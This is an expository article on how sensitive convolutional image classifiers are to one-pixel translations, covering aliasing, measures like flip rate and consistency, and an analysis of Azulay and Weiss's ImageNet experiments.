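# Measured sensitivity of image classifiers to one-pixel translations

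## What shift invariance is and why convolutional networks were expected to have it

An image classifier is shift invariant if its output stays the same when the picture moves horizontally or vertically and changes in no other way. Human vision comes close to this, since people still recognize a dog in a photograph when the camera points slightly further to the left. Engineers long assumed that convolutional networks were shift invariant by construction. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that three widely used networks were not, and that moving an object by a single pixel could sharply change the probability assigned to the correct class. Several groups have since measured how common such changes are, reporting rates from about 2% to about 40% of images. The rates differ largely because the groups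 count different things and move the picture in different ways.

### From pixels to a class

An image classifier maps a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue, to a list of probabilities, one per class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest is the top-1 prediction. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. They resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out a 224 by 224 window, a routine that Shifman and Weiss (2024) call the standard protocol in *Lost in Translation*. In testing, the window is normally centred, so the network doesn't receive the outer 16 pixels on each side.

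A convolutional neural network turns this grid into probabilities layer by layer. A convolution slides a filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. In one dimension, with a filter of two weights, the output is

y[n] = w[0]·x[n] + w[1]·x[n+1],

and the weights do not depend on n. The output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

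A filter's stride is the number of positions it moves at each step. With stride 1 it visits every position, and with stride 2 it visits every second one, which halves the width and height of the map. Networks also shrink their maps with max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in a small window and usually move with stride 2. Designers shrink the maps to save a lot of computation and to let later filters cover more of the picture. Five halvings give a total stride of 32, which reduces a 224 by 224 input to a 7 by 7 map. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the average of its values. A last layer converts these averages into class probabilities.

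### Why a network without stride is invariant

Write T for a shift by some chosen number of pixels. A function f is shift-invariant if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every picture x and every shift T. It is shift-equivariant if

f(T(x)) = T(f(x)),

that is, if shifting the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then shifting the output. A class label ought to be invariant. A feature map ought to be equivariant, since a detector for dogs' ears should respond three pixels further right when the dog is three pixels further right.

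Convolution with stride 1 is equivariant because the weights are the same everywhere. If x moves one place, the products that made up y[n] turn up unchanged at the neighbouring position, and y moves one place as well. The ReLU treats each number separately and does not disturb this. A stack of such layers is therefore equivariant, however deep it is. Global average pooling is invariant, since the average of a set of numbers does not depend on where in the map they stand. With f for the stack and g for the pooling and the layers after it, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, put the argument in one line:

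g(f(T(x))) = g(T(f(x))) = g(f(x)).

The first equality uses the equivariance of f, and the second uses the invariance of g. Neither property depends on training, so the result holds for any weights and any picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training set.

The argument above, however, assumes an image without edges. Real networks pad the border of each map, typically with zeros, so a filter responds differently near the border than in the middle. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) showed that a network with one convolutional layer and global max-pooling, which should have lost all information about position, learned to classify perfectly where in the image a patch lay. Deep networks stack so many filters that the effect of the border can reach well into the interior.

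### The expectation behind the design

The goal of recognising patterns regardless of their position predates modern deep learning. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network for pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position", in the words of its title. The network alternated two kinds of cell, modelled on findings about the visual cortex of animals. S-cells detected a local feature, such as the corner at the top of the letter A. All the S-cells in one plane had the same input weights at different positions, which amounts to convolution. Each C-cell took its input from a patch of S-cells in one plane and responded if any of them responded strongly. When the pattern moved a little, a neighbouring S-cell responded instead, and the C-cell kept responding.

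The planes also became smaller with depth, from 16 by 16 cells at the input through 10 by 10 and 6 by 6 to a single cell at the end. Fukushima's simulation presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions, and he reported that position did not affect the response of the last layer at all. He thought the random positions were unnecessary and that learning would have been easier with every digit in the same place. On this view, the invariance came from the wiring. Five digits on a grid of 256 cells are weak evidence about how a network would handle photographs, but the same reasoning carried over to later convolutional networks. Michaeli and colleagues describe the common assumption that these networks consisted only of shift-equivariant operations and so had to produce invariant outputs. Azulay and Weiss describe a belief that convolution and pooling give invariance "for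 free".

### What stride does to the argument

The assumption that convolutional networks are shift-invariant doesn't account for stride. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example using the signal [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1]. Max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 takes the maximum of each of the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), which gives [0,1,0,1]. Shifting the signal one place to the left and wrapping the first value around to the end changes the pairs to (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the output becomes [1,1,1,1].

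Zhang explains what went wrong by splitting max pooling into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second value.

| Step | Original signal | Signal moved by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 | 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0 |
| Maximum of each neighbouring pair, stride 1 | 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 | 1,1,1,0,1,1,1,0 |
| Average at this stage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Every second value | 0,1,0,1 | 1,1,1,1 |
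| Average after subsampling | 0.5 | 1 |

The maximum operation is equivariant: its output for the moved signal is its output for the original, moved by one. Only the subsampling breaks equivariance, because it keeps the even positions of the grid wherever the signal lies. Global average pooling cannot correct this, because the average it passes to the last layer has doubled from 0.5 to 1. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same maximum and subsampling to the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The output is 1, 3, 5 before the shift and 2, 4, 6 after it. The two lists have no number in common, so sliding one cannot produce the other.

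This distortion is called aliasing. The stride-1 row of the table, 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, is the sum of a constant 0.75, a slow wave that repeats −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, and a fast ripple that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. Sampling every second position always lands on the same point in the ripple's cycle, where its value is −0.25 for even positions and +0.25 for odd ones. The ripple therefore becomes part of the constant in the samples, lowering their average to 0.5 or raising it to 1. Under the sampling theorem from signal processing, samples represent a signal faithfully only if their rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. The ripple is too fast for a stride of 2. Blurring the map before subsampling would weaken the ripple, which is the idea behind anti-aliasing.

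Signal-processing researchers knew this well before deep networks. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail and subsample each band. They chose an input that produced exactly one non-zero coefficient, moved it by one sample, and found the coefficients scattered within and across the bands. They wrote that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling" unless the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system. They also defined a weaker property, shiftability, which holds when the retained samples are enough to reconstruct the values in between. Azulay and Weiss proved that global pooling over the retained samples is invariant whenever the feature map is shiftable, so stride does not break the invariance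 of the pooled output if the map is smooth enough.

Without smoothness, exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total stride. Zhang traced this loss through a version of VGG, a standard convolutional network with five max-pooling layers of stride 2, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Every layer up to the first subsampling was exactly equivariant. After it, only even shifts preserved exact equivariance, and each further subsampling doubled the required step, to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels. Zhang's images wrap around at the edges, so a shift of 32 pixels returns an image to its starting position, and the last layer is not guaranteed to be equivariant to any real shift. On a larger image, a total stride of 32 in both directions guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 1,024. In the 2018 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss put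 the total stride of InceptionResNet-V2, the deepest of their three networks, at 45, which reduces this to one shift in 2,025.

None of this determines how much the output changes under the other shifts. A network may have learned filters smooth enough that little aliasing occurs, in which case its probabilities hardly change. The size of the change has to be measured, for instance by the flip rate (the share of images whose top-1 prediction changes under a stated shift) or by consistency (how often two shifted versions of an image get the same top-1 prediction).

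### Three ways to move a picture

Anyone who shifts an image has to decide what happens at its borders, and experiments on classifiers have used three approaches.

A crop shift moves the window inside a larger picture. A 224-pixel window in a 256-pixel image has 33 possible positions in each direction, or 1,089 in all. When the window moves one pixel to the right, the leftmost column of pixels disappears, a new column enters on the right, and everything else moves one place to the left. Shifman and Weiss regard this as the realistic case because the same thing happens when a camera turns by a small angle about its optical centre. A crop shift also changes the content slightly, and a large one may move the object out of the frame, so no network could be invariant to every crop shift. Experimenters therefore use only windows that contain the whole object.

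In a circular shift, pixels that leave one side of the image come back on the other. For an image of height H and width W, the new value at row h and column w is the old value at row (h − Δh) mod H and column (w − Δw) mod W. Zhang used circular shifts in the CIFAR-10 experiments because they neither add nor remove pixels, so if the convolutions also wrap around, any failure of equivariance must come from the network and not from the border. These shifts are unrealistic for most photographs because they create a visible seam. Michaeli and colleagues describe some cases where no seam appears. A retinal scan lies on a uniform background, so a circular shift looks just like the eye moving within the frame, and a panoramic camera with a 360-degree view does wrap around horizontally.

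In an embedded shift, the experimenter shrinks the picture, places it inside a larger frame, and fills the rest with black or with plausible surroundings generated by inpainting. The small picture can then move within the frame without losing any pixels, much like a small object crossing the view of a stationary camera. However, the objects are smaller than in most training photographs, so the network has to cope with an unusual size as well as with the shift.

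All three normally use whole pixels. Michaeli and colleagues point out that a real camera's movement would rarely shift the image by a whole number of pixels, so their tests include shifts by fractions of a pixel, which require interpolating between the recorded values.

### Full and partial invariance

Training might produce shift invariance even if the architecture does not. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of the images. Its most common form for this purpose is random cropping, which cuts a window from a random place in an image each time the image comes up in training. Azulay and Weiss note that a given crop and its copy one pixel over are then equally likely to appear, both with the same label. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right labels, and the loss is low only if the network gets both crops right. All three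 networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had been trained this way, but a one-pixel shift could still change their answers.

Their explanation distinguishes full from partial invariance. A fully invariant network gives the same output for every shift of any pattern, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. The loss is computed only on training images, so it can reach zero with partial invariance alone, and it doesn't reward the network for treating an unfamiliar image the same way in two positions. Similarly, *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) argues that augmentation can make a network more robust to small shifts but does not enforce true invariance.

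Full invariance is attainable at small scale. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks on CIFAR-10, modeled on the early network AlexNet, one with subsampling and one without. Both classified about 80% of the images correctly. When tested on shrunken images against a black background, at sizes not seen in training, the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, as expected from the one-line proof. Larger images require far more computation without subsampling. For a 224 by 224 image, the last feature map has 50,176 positions without stride, compared with 49 in a network with a total stride of 32. Azulay and Weiss judged the approach infeasible for images much larger than CIFAR's.

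## How changes in a classifier's output are measured

All measures of sensitivity to shifts use an image and at least one shifted copy, but they record different things about the classifier's outputs, so a network can look stable on one measure and fragile on another.

In the formulas below, p_c(x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x, f(x) is the top-1 prediction, and T(x) is the shifted image. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

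### Comparing a picture with one shifted copy

The flip rate, which Azulay and Weiss write as P(top-1 change), is the simplest measure. Over N images, each moved by one pixel in their tests,

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(T(x_i)) ≠ f(x_i)].

The test applies the same kind of shift to every image, for example one pixel diagonally, without searching for a harmful one. A flip rate of 10% therefore means that an arbitrary small shift changes the classifier's prediction for one image in ten.

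The flip rate depends only on the ranking of the classes. It stays the same if an engineer rescales a network's final scores to make its probabilities more or less extreme, so it is convenient for comparing networks with different levels of confidence. But it doesn't measure how far the probabilities move. An image flips if its top two classes, at 41% and 40%, trade places, a change of one point each, but not if its top class drops from 95% to 55%.

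Azulay and Weiss therefore report the mean absolute change as well, partly to rule out that flips come only from near-ties. It follows the class that was on top before the shift:

mean absolute change = (1/N) · Σ |p_c(T(x_i)) − p_c(x_i)|, where c = f(x_i).

The two images above contribute 0.01 and 0.40 to the mean. Because of the absolute value, a rise in confidence counts the same as a fall. The mean also gives little information about how the changes are distributed. A value of 0.04 could come from a network whose confidence changes by 0.04 on every image, or from one whose confidence drops from 1 to 0 on 4% of images and stays the same on the rest.

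The mean absolute change also depends on how confident a network tends to be. Suppose there are only two classes, and their raw scores differ by 2 before the shift and by 1 after it. The softmax function, which is usually used to convert scores into probabilities, gives the top class 88.1% before the shift and 73.1% after it, a change of 15.0 points. Halving all the scores makes the change 10.9 points, and doubling them makes it 10.1 points, although the ranking is the same in all three cases. Because networks differ in how confident they tend to be, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) left class probabilities out of their measures in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

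The 2018 preprint by Azulay and Weiss used a different count, which they called jaggedness. A one-pixel step is jagged if the correct class y enters or leaves the network's five most probable classes, that is, if

1[y is in the top five for x] ≠ 1[y is in the top five for T(x)].

This measure requires correct labels, unlike the flip rate. It also misses many changes that a user would notice. The correct class can fall from first place at 90% to third at 8% without a jagged step, while a fall from fifth at 1.1% to sixth at 1.0% counts as one. An image whose correct class never reaches the top five contributes nothing, however much the network's other predictions change.

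### Comparing many positions

To measure consistency, Zhang draws both shifts at random. Averaged over images and pairs of shifts T₁ and T₂,

consistency = E 1[f(T₁(x)) = f(T₂(x))].

Shifman and Weiss leave one of the two images unshifted and measure consistency as E 1[f(x) = f(T(x))], which is one minus the flip rate averaged over the allowed shifts. They describe consistency as the probability that a random shift will change the output, but their formula gives the probability that the output stays the same, so a higher value means a more stable network.

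A fairly stable network looks about twice as unstable when its answers at two random positions are compared as when its answer at a random position is compared with its answer at the original. For one image, let q_k be the share of positions at which the network answers class k. The answers at two random positions agree with probability Σ q_k². If a small share e of positions gives a second class and all the others give the first, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is almost 2e. If the original position gives the first class, the answer at a random position differs from the original answer with probability e.

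The range of allowed shifts also affects measured sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, Zhang's circular shifts can place a copy at any of 1,024 positions, so two random copies may lie many pixels apart. Shifman and Weiss report separate figures for shifts of 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels.

Worst-case robustness replaces the random shift with the most damaging one in an allowed set:

worst-case robustness = (1/N) · Σ min over T of 1[f(x_i) = f(T(x_i))].

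Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed shift. Shifman and Weiss call this adversarial robustness, imagining an adversary who can choose the shift but cannot otherwise change the image. It can never exceed the consistency measured from the original position over the same shifts, and it can be much lower. For example, suppose consistency over the eight one-pixel shifts is 98%. If each failure falls on a different image, 16% of images fail at least once and worst-case robustness is 84%. If all the failures fall on images that fail at every shift, it is 98%.

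Worst-case accuracy gives an image a zero if the classifier mislabels it at any tested position, so an image mislabeled at one position out of eight scores the same as an image mislabeled at all eight. Adding shifts to the tested set can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the figure means little unless the set is reported with it.

Zhang's stricter version requires the prediction to be correct at every position. A maximum shift of 2 pixels gives a 5 by 5 window with 25 positions, and a maximum of 0 gives ordinary accuracy. An image that gets the same wrong label at every position passes Shifman and Weiss's test but fails Zhang's.

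Zhang also measures how much the probability of the correct class y varies over all shifts of one image:

spread(x) = √Var(p_y(T(x))), with the variance taken over all T.

This is a standard deviation, and Zhang plots its distribution over the test images. It uses the full range of confidence, but it can hide a rare failure. If the probability is 0.9 at 1,023 positions and 0 at the remaining one, the standard deviation is only about 0.028. It also does not depend on where the changes occur. If the probability is 0.9 at half the positions and 0.5 at the other half, the standard deviation is 0.2, whether the two values alternate from pixel to pixel or each fill a solid block.

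### One image at nine positions

A small example can be used to compare the measures. An image can move by at most one pixel horizontally, vertically or diagonally, which gives nine positions in a 3 by 3 grid. At the centre and seven of its neighbours, the network predicts the correct class, A, with a probability of 0.60. At the remaining neighbour it predicts class B, with a probability of 0.50 for B and 0.30 for A.

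| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the centre | 7 of 8 neighbours | 87.5% |
| Agreement of two random positions | (8² + 1²) / 9² = 65/81 | 80.2% |
| Worst-case robustness | one neighbour differs | 0 |
| Mean absolute change over the neighbours | 0.30 / 8 | 0.0375 |
| Spread of the correct-class probability | 0.30 · √8 / 9 | 0.094 |
| Jagged steps from the centre | A stays in the top five | 0 |

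The calculation for two random positions allows both to be the same. If they must differ, the agreement is 56/72, or 77.8%. A flip test with a single fixed shift records a flip for this image only if the shift leads to the odd neighbour. Over a large set of such images, with the odd neighbour in a random direction each time, the same network would have a flip rate of 12.5% and a worst-case robustness of 0%.

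### Flips between successive frames

ImageNet-P, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies ten kinds of small change to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, rotation and translation. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, the picture moves from right to left by one pixel per frame, so the last frame is shifted about 30 pixels from the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's perturbations but allow random cropping, although they acknowledge that it overlaps with translation.

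For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability compares each frame with the one before it:

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σ_i Σ_j 1[f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})], with j running from 2 to n in sequence i.

For noise, where successive frames have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean image instead. They then divide a network's flip probability by AlexNet's and call the quotient the Flip Rate, though it is not a share of images. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, they report a mean Flip Rate of 58.0% over the ten kinds of change. Zhang also gives the average flip probability for the same architecture before this division, which is 7.9%.

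Flip probability, which compares neighbouring frames, and consistency, which compares random pairs of frames, can rank two images in opposite orders. If the network answers A in 31 frames except for a single B in the middle, its answer changes twice in 30 steps, a flip probability of 6.7%, and two random frames agree 93.8% of the time. If it instead answers A for the first 15 frames and B for the last 16, its answer changes only once, a flip probability of 3.3%, but two random frames agree only 50.1% of the time. Flip probability is the better test for flicker in a video, and consistency is better for testing whether an object keeps its label across the whole range of positions.

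Hendrycks and Dietterich add a top-5 distance for cases where a user sees the five best guesses. It is zero if the five classes keep their order. Swapping the top two classes gives a distance of 2, exchanging the fifth and sixth gives 1, and reversing all five gives 12. The benchmark averages this distance over successive frames and again divides by AlexNet's figure. Unlike the flip probability, it can change when the top-1 prediction stays the same but the classes below it are reordered.

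### Comparing features instead of labels

Many systems use an image network without its 1,000 classes. They take the feature vector, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes for an image, and pass it on to some other task. Shifman and Weiss point out that a stable label doesn't guarantee a stable vector, whereas a stable vector does guarantee a stable label. For large pretrained models they therefore also measure nearest-neighbour consistency. Let R(x) be the image whose features are most similar to those of x, out of a collection of 1,300 images from the same class. Then

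nearest-neighbour consistency = E 1[R(x) = R(T(x))].

The worst-case version again requires the same retrieved image under every allowed shift. A shift almost always changes the feature vector slightly, and there is no obvious threshold above which the change matters. Retrieval provides one by counting a change only if it alters which image in the collection is nearest. The result therefore depends on the collection. When two photographs are almost equally similar to x, a negligible change in the features can swap them. Swaps become easier when the collection has more images from the same class, because the second-nearest image tends to be closer, while an isolated photograph can remain the nearest through a much larger change. A low retrieval score is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than an equally low score on class labels.

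Other measures are computed from the network's internal values. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, note that most earlier work examined only the final output, often by plotting accuracy against the size of a transformation. They propose measuring how much the value of each unit in each layer varies when the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues (2009) set a threshold for each unit so that it fired on 1% of inputs, then compared how often it fired on transformed images with how often it fired in general. Zhang compares whole feature maps, using the cosine distance between the shifted map of the original image and the map of the shifted image.

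Measures of internal change can locate the layer at which a network loses its invariance, and this layer may differ between two networks with the same flip rate. These measures alone can't establish whether the final answer changes, because later layers can cancel or amplify an internal change.

### Flips, errors and averages

A flip is a change in the predicted class, and the new prediction may be better than the old one. For example, a network might classify 760 of 1,000 images correctly. After a one-pixel shift, 30 images might go from right to wrong, 28 from wrong to right, and 12 from one wrong class to another. The flip rate would be 7% (70 of 1,000), but accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, from 76% to 75.8%.

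The accuracies before and after the shift, a and b, limit the flip rate. The flip rate is at least the change in accuracy, which is 0.2% in this example. The network classifies at least a + b − 1 of the images correctly both times, and its prediction can't flip on those images, so the flip rate is at most 2 − a − b, or 48.2%. Any flip rate in this range fits the same two accuracies, so a study that reports only accuracy on shifted images leaves the flip rate almost entirely open.

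Averages of the loss conceal flips for the same reason. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to build adversarial examples, images with small, deliberately misleading alterations, that are meant to work against many networks. The method required the gradient of the loss (the direction in which each pixel should change to raise it) on every shifted copy of an image. To avoid computing all of these gradients, Dong and colleagues assumed that a network treats a slightly shifted copy almost like the original. They checked this on 1,000 images and four ImageNet networks, shifting each image by −10 to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically and averaging the loss over all the images at each of the 441 positions. The averages formed generally smooth surfaces, and they concluded that translation invariance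 was "almost held within a small range".

The smooth surfaces don't support that conclusion for individual images. If one image's loss alternates between 0.1 and 2.0 as the image moves, and another's alternates in the opposite order, their average is 1.05 everywhere. More generally, if each image's loss fluctuates independently by about 1 from position to position, the average over 1,000 images fluctuates by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. We would therefore expect a surface that smooth even from a network whose answers change often. Dong and colleagues needed an assumption about the gradient for each image, which the averaged loss does not test. Their attack succeeded against the defences they tried, but an approximation can be useful for an attack without being accurate for each image.

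Averaging over images is the right way to find a systematic effect of position. For instance, Zhang's maps of accuracy for every shift show whether a network does worse on displaced objects in general.

High stability can also mislead. A classifier that answers "goldfish" for every picture has a flip rate of 0, a consistency of 100% and a worst-case robustness of 100%, but on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes its accuracy is only 0.1%. Heavily blurring a real network's feature maps could likewise raise its consistency while removing the detail it needs to tell similar classes apart. Zhang therefore plots consistency against accuracy. The goldfish classifier scores only 0.1% on his worst-case test, which requires a correct answer at every position. Even so, a score of 70% on that test could come from a perfectly stable network with 70% accuracy or from a network with 90% accuracy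 that fails on a further 20% of images at some position, so the ordinary accuracy is needed to tell them apart.

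## Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel tests on ImageNet classifiers

In a 2018 preprint, Azulay and Weiss made an early count of how often a one-pixel shift changes the predictions of networks trained on ImageNet. They embedded each of 200 ImageNet photographs in a larger frame with inpainted surroundings and moved it within the frame. About 28% of the images were jagged, meaning that a one-pixel step moved the correct class into or out of the top five. With only 200 images, sampling error alone gives that figure a margin of about ±6 percentage points.

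The three networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, which have 16, 50 and 134 layers. The deeper networks were more sensitive to one-pixel translations, even though accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images also rose with depth, from 71.5% to 75.9% to 80.4%.

The artificial pixels in the inpainted surroundings might have caused the jumps, so Azulay and Weiss repeated the test with windows cropped from the original photographs, choosing windows that kept the object in view. Their 2019 journal version quantifies the difference between cropping and framing. It also replaces the jaggedness count with the flip rate and the mean absolute change, and uses 1,000 images instead of 200.

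### The four protocols

For the 2019 experiment, Azulay and Weiss used the same three trained networks from Keras as before, along with VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. DenseNet121 is a 121-layer network in which layers receive the feature maps of many earlier layers as input. In each trial, they took a random image from the validation set and made two versions that differed by one pixel. They ran the network on both and recorded whether the top-1 prediction changed and how much the probability of the first version's top class changed. They made the two versions in four ways.

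The crop protocol takes a random square from the original photograph, following a common training recipe in which crops cover 8% to 100% of the picture's area, and resizes the square to 224 by 224 pixels. Moving the square one pixel diagonally gives the second version.

In the black-frame protocol, Azulay and Weiss shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it at a random location in a black 224 by 224 image. They then moved it by one pixel to make the second version. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in ImageNet, shrinks to 133 by 100 pixels, so black fills almost three-quarters of the input.

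The inpainting protocol changes only the picture's surroundings, so the objects remain just as small. A simple algorithm replaces each black pixel there with a weighted average of nearby pixels in the picture, which removes the hard edge between picture and frame.

The last protocol keeps the picture's location in the black frame fixed and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101. This rescaling is related to translation because enlarging a picture by 1% moves each of its parts by a different fraction of a pixel. Azulay and Weiss extended their result on shiftable feature maps to such transformations. If each region of the image moves by its own constant amount, and each feature responds only to material inside one region, global pooling still gives the same output as long as the map is smooth enough for its stride. A map that is too sharp for its stride should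 therefore make the pooled output change under small rescalings as well as under shifts.

A random crop can cut off parts of the photograph that help to identify the object, while embedding gives the photograph an unusual border, although some ImageNet images already have black borders. After examining example pairs, Azulay and Weiss judged that people couldn't see the difference between the two versions and could recognise the objects as easily as in the original photographs, but they did not test this on human viewers. It is easy to accept that people can't see a one-pixel shift, but harder to accept that they recognise the objects as easily, since a small object in a cluttered photograph can be hard to make out once the photograph is only 100 pixels high.

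### Flip rates in the two packages

For the crop and black-frame protocols, Azulay and Weiss published figures from both packages.

| Network | Package | Flip rate, crop | Flip rate, black frame | Mean absolute change, crop | Mean absolute change, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
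| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The differences among the three PyTorch networks are too small to support a ranking. With 1,000 images, the margin of sampling error is about 1.5 points for a rate near 6% and about 2.5 points for a rate near 20%, while the crop rates range only from 6.1% to 6.8% and the black-frame rates from 18% to 20%. The rates also show no effect of depth, although the networks range from 16 layers to 121. Among the Keras networks, ResNet50 flips almost three times as often as VGG16 under both protocols. The preprint's finding that deeper networks are more fragile therefore holds for the Keras networks it tested, but the PyTorch results don't support extending it to deeper networks in general.

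The black frame raises every network's flip rate by a factor of two to three, but raises the mean absolute change by less. The clearest case is the Keras version of VGG16, whose flip rate more than doubles while its mean absolute change goes from 0.027 to 0.030. One likely reason is that the networks are less confident on shrunken images, so small changes in probability are enough to swap the top two classes. The probabilities still change by 9 percentage points on average for the Keras ResNet50 in the black frame, but that average includes the images that didn't flip. The average change on the flipped images alone would be a better test for near-ties, but the paper doesn't include it.

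The test counts a flip from one wrong class to another the same as any other flip. A network that makes many mistakes on unusually small objects may well produce more of these wrong-to-wrong flips in the black frame than on crops. If so, the increase in flips overstates the increase in correct answers lost to a shift.

### Where the figure of 30% comes from

Azulay and Weiss write in the introduction to their 2019 paper that the chance of a changed output after moving a randomly chosen image down by one pixel "can be as high as 30%". This is the paper's most often cited figure. The images and their positions in the frame are random, but the rate applies only to the protocols that shrink the photograph to 100 pixels, and to the worse networks. The closest value in the published table is 29%, for the Keras ResNet50 with the photograph in a black frame. The same network's output changes on 14%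 of crops, and the outputs of the other networks in the table change on 5% to 7% of crops. When Azulay and Weiss embedded pictures at nearly the full input size, the rate fell to about 10%.

In the 2019 measurements on ordinary photographs, a one-pixel shift changed roughly one answer in 15 to 20 for most of the networks and one in seven for the worst.

### Why the two versions of ResNet50 differ by a factor of two

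The two versions of ResNet50 differ by 8 points under crops. This gap is about six times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance. Azulay and Weiss remarked that the numbers vary but that failures are common across packages, and did not look into the cause.

Part of the explanation may be that the two networks have different architectures. At three points in ResNet50, a block of three convolutions, with filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 positions, halves the width and height of the map, so one of the convolutions has to have a stride of 2. The documentation of PyTorch's *ResNet* states that its version puts this stride in the 3 by 3 convolution, while the original paper put it in the first 1 by 1 convolution. The Keras network presumably follows the original placement, because the Keras documentation page *Applications* states that its ResNet50 weights come from Kaiming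 He, the first author of the original ResNet paper.

The placement matters for aliasing because a 1 by 1 filter covers a single position. With a stride of 2 in both directions, it reads one position in four and ignores the other three-quarters of the map, as *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out. In a one-dimensional example, suppose a detector responds sharply to a dog's ear and its map is 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, with positions numbered from 0. A filter of width 1 with weight 1 and a stride of 2 reads positions 0, 2 and 4, and its outputs add up to 4. If the dog moves one pixel to the right, the response moves to position 3, the filter misses it, and the outputs add up to 0 whatever the weight.

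A filter of width 3 with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, centred on the same positions 0, 2 and 4, gives 0, 2 and 0 before the move and 0, 1 and 1 after it, because the response now falls within two windows. The total is 2 in each case, so global pooling would give the same result. A filter with weights 0, 1 and 0 would behave like the filter of width 1. With the PyTorch design, training can therefore find weights that tolerate the shift, but it isn't guaranteed to. The design also keeps a 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2 on the shortcut. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that this convolution also ignores three-quarters of its input, and proposes putting an average-pooling layer before it.

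This is consistent with the Keras ResNet50 being worse under both protocols. It can't explain VGG16, which has no such blocks and subsamples only with max-pooling. The PyTorch VGG16 is more fragile than the Keras version in the black frame, at 18% against 11%, and the two are about equal on crops. According to the Keras documentation, its VGG16 weights come from the Oxford group that designed the network, so the two versions were trained separately. Training recipes differ in how they crop and resize images, how long they run and how strongly they penalise large weights, and any of these could affect behaviour on pictures unlike the training set. Differences in the test software, such as the routine that resizes the photographs, are another possible explanation.

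DenseNet121 is another reason for caution about the architectural explanation. Three of the five steps that halve its resolution average 2-by-2 blocks, so they use every position, yet its rates match those of the PyTorch ResNet50.

Separating the causes would require training the network with each placement of the stride, using the same recipe, and repeating this several times to measure how much the flip rate varies between training runs. Azulay and Weiss did not train ImageNet networks for this comparison. Until someone does, the 14% and 6.1% flip rates are best read as properties of two particular sets of weights. A flip rate quoted for "ResNet50" without naming the package could be off by a factor of two.

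### A pixel of the photograph or a pixel of the input

The crop protocol leaves some doubt about the size of the shift. Azulay and Weiss describe choosing a square within the original image, resizing it to 224 by 224, and then shifting "that square by one pixel diagonally". This most naturally refers to the square in the original photograph, so the shift would come before the resizing. Shifting after resizing would need an extra row and column of resized pixels beyond the edge of the 224 by 224 crop, and the paper describes no step that supplies them. However, in the same sentence they say that the two resulting images differ by a translation of a single pixel, which is exactly consistent with a shift before resizing only if the original square is 224 pixels wide.

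For a square of side c, a one-pixel move in the photograph shifts the network's input by 224/c pixels. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the largest square has a side of 375, so the shift is 0.6 input pixels. The smallest square, with 8% of the photograph's area, has a side of about 122, so the shift is 1.8 input pixels. If the areas are spread evenly between these extremes, the average shift is about 0.9 input pixels, and nearly three-quarters of the image pairs have a shift of less than one input pixel.

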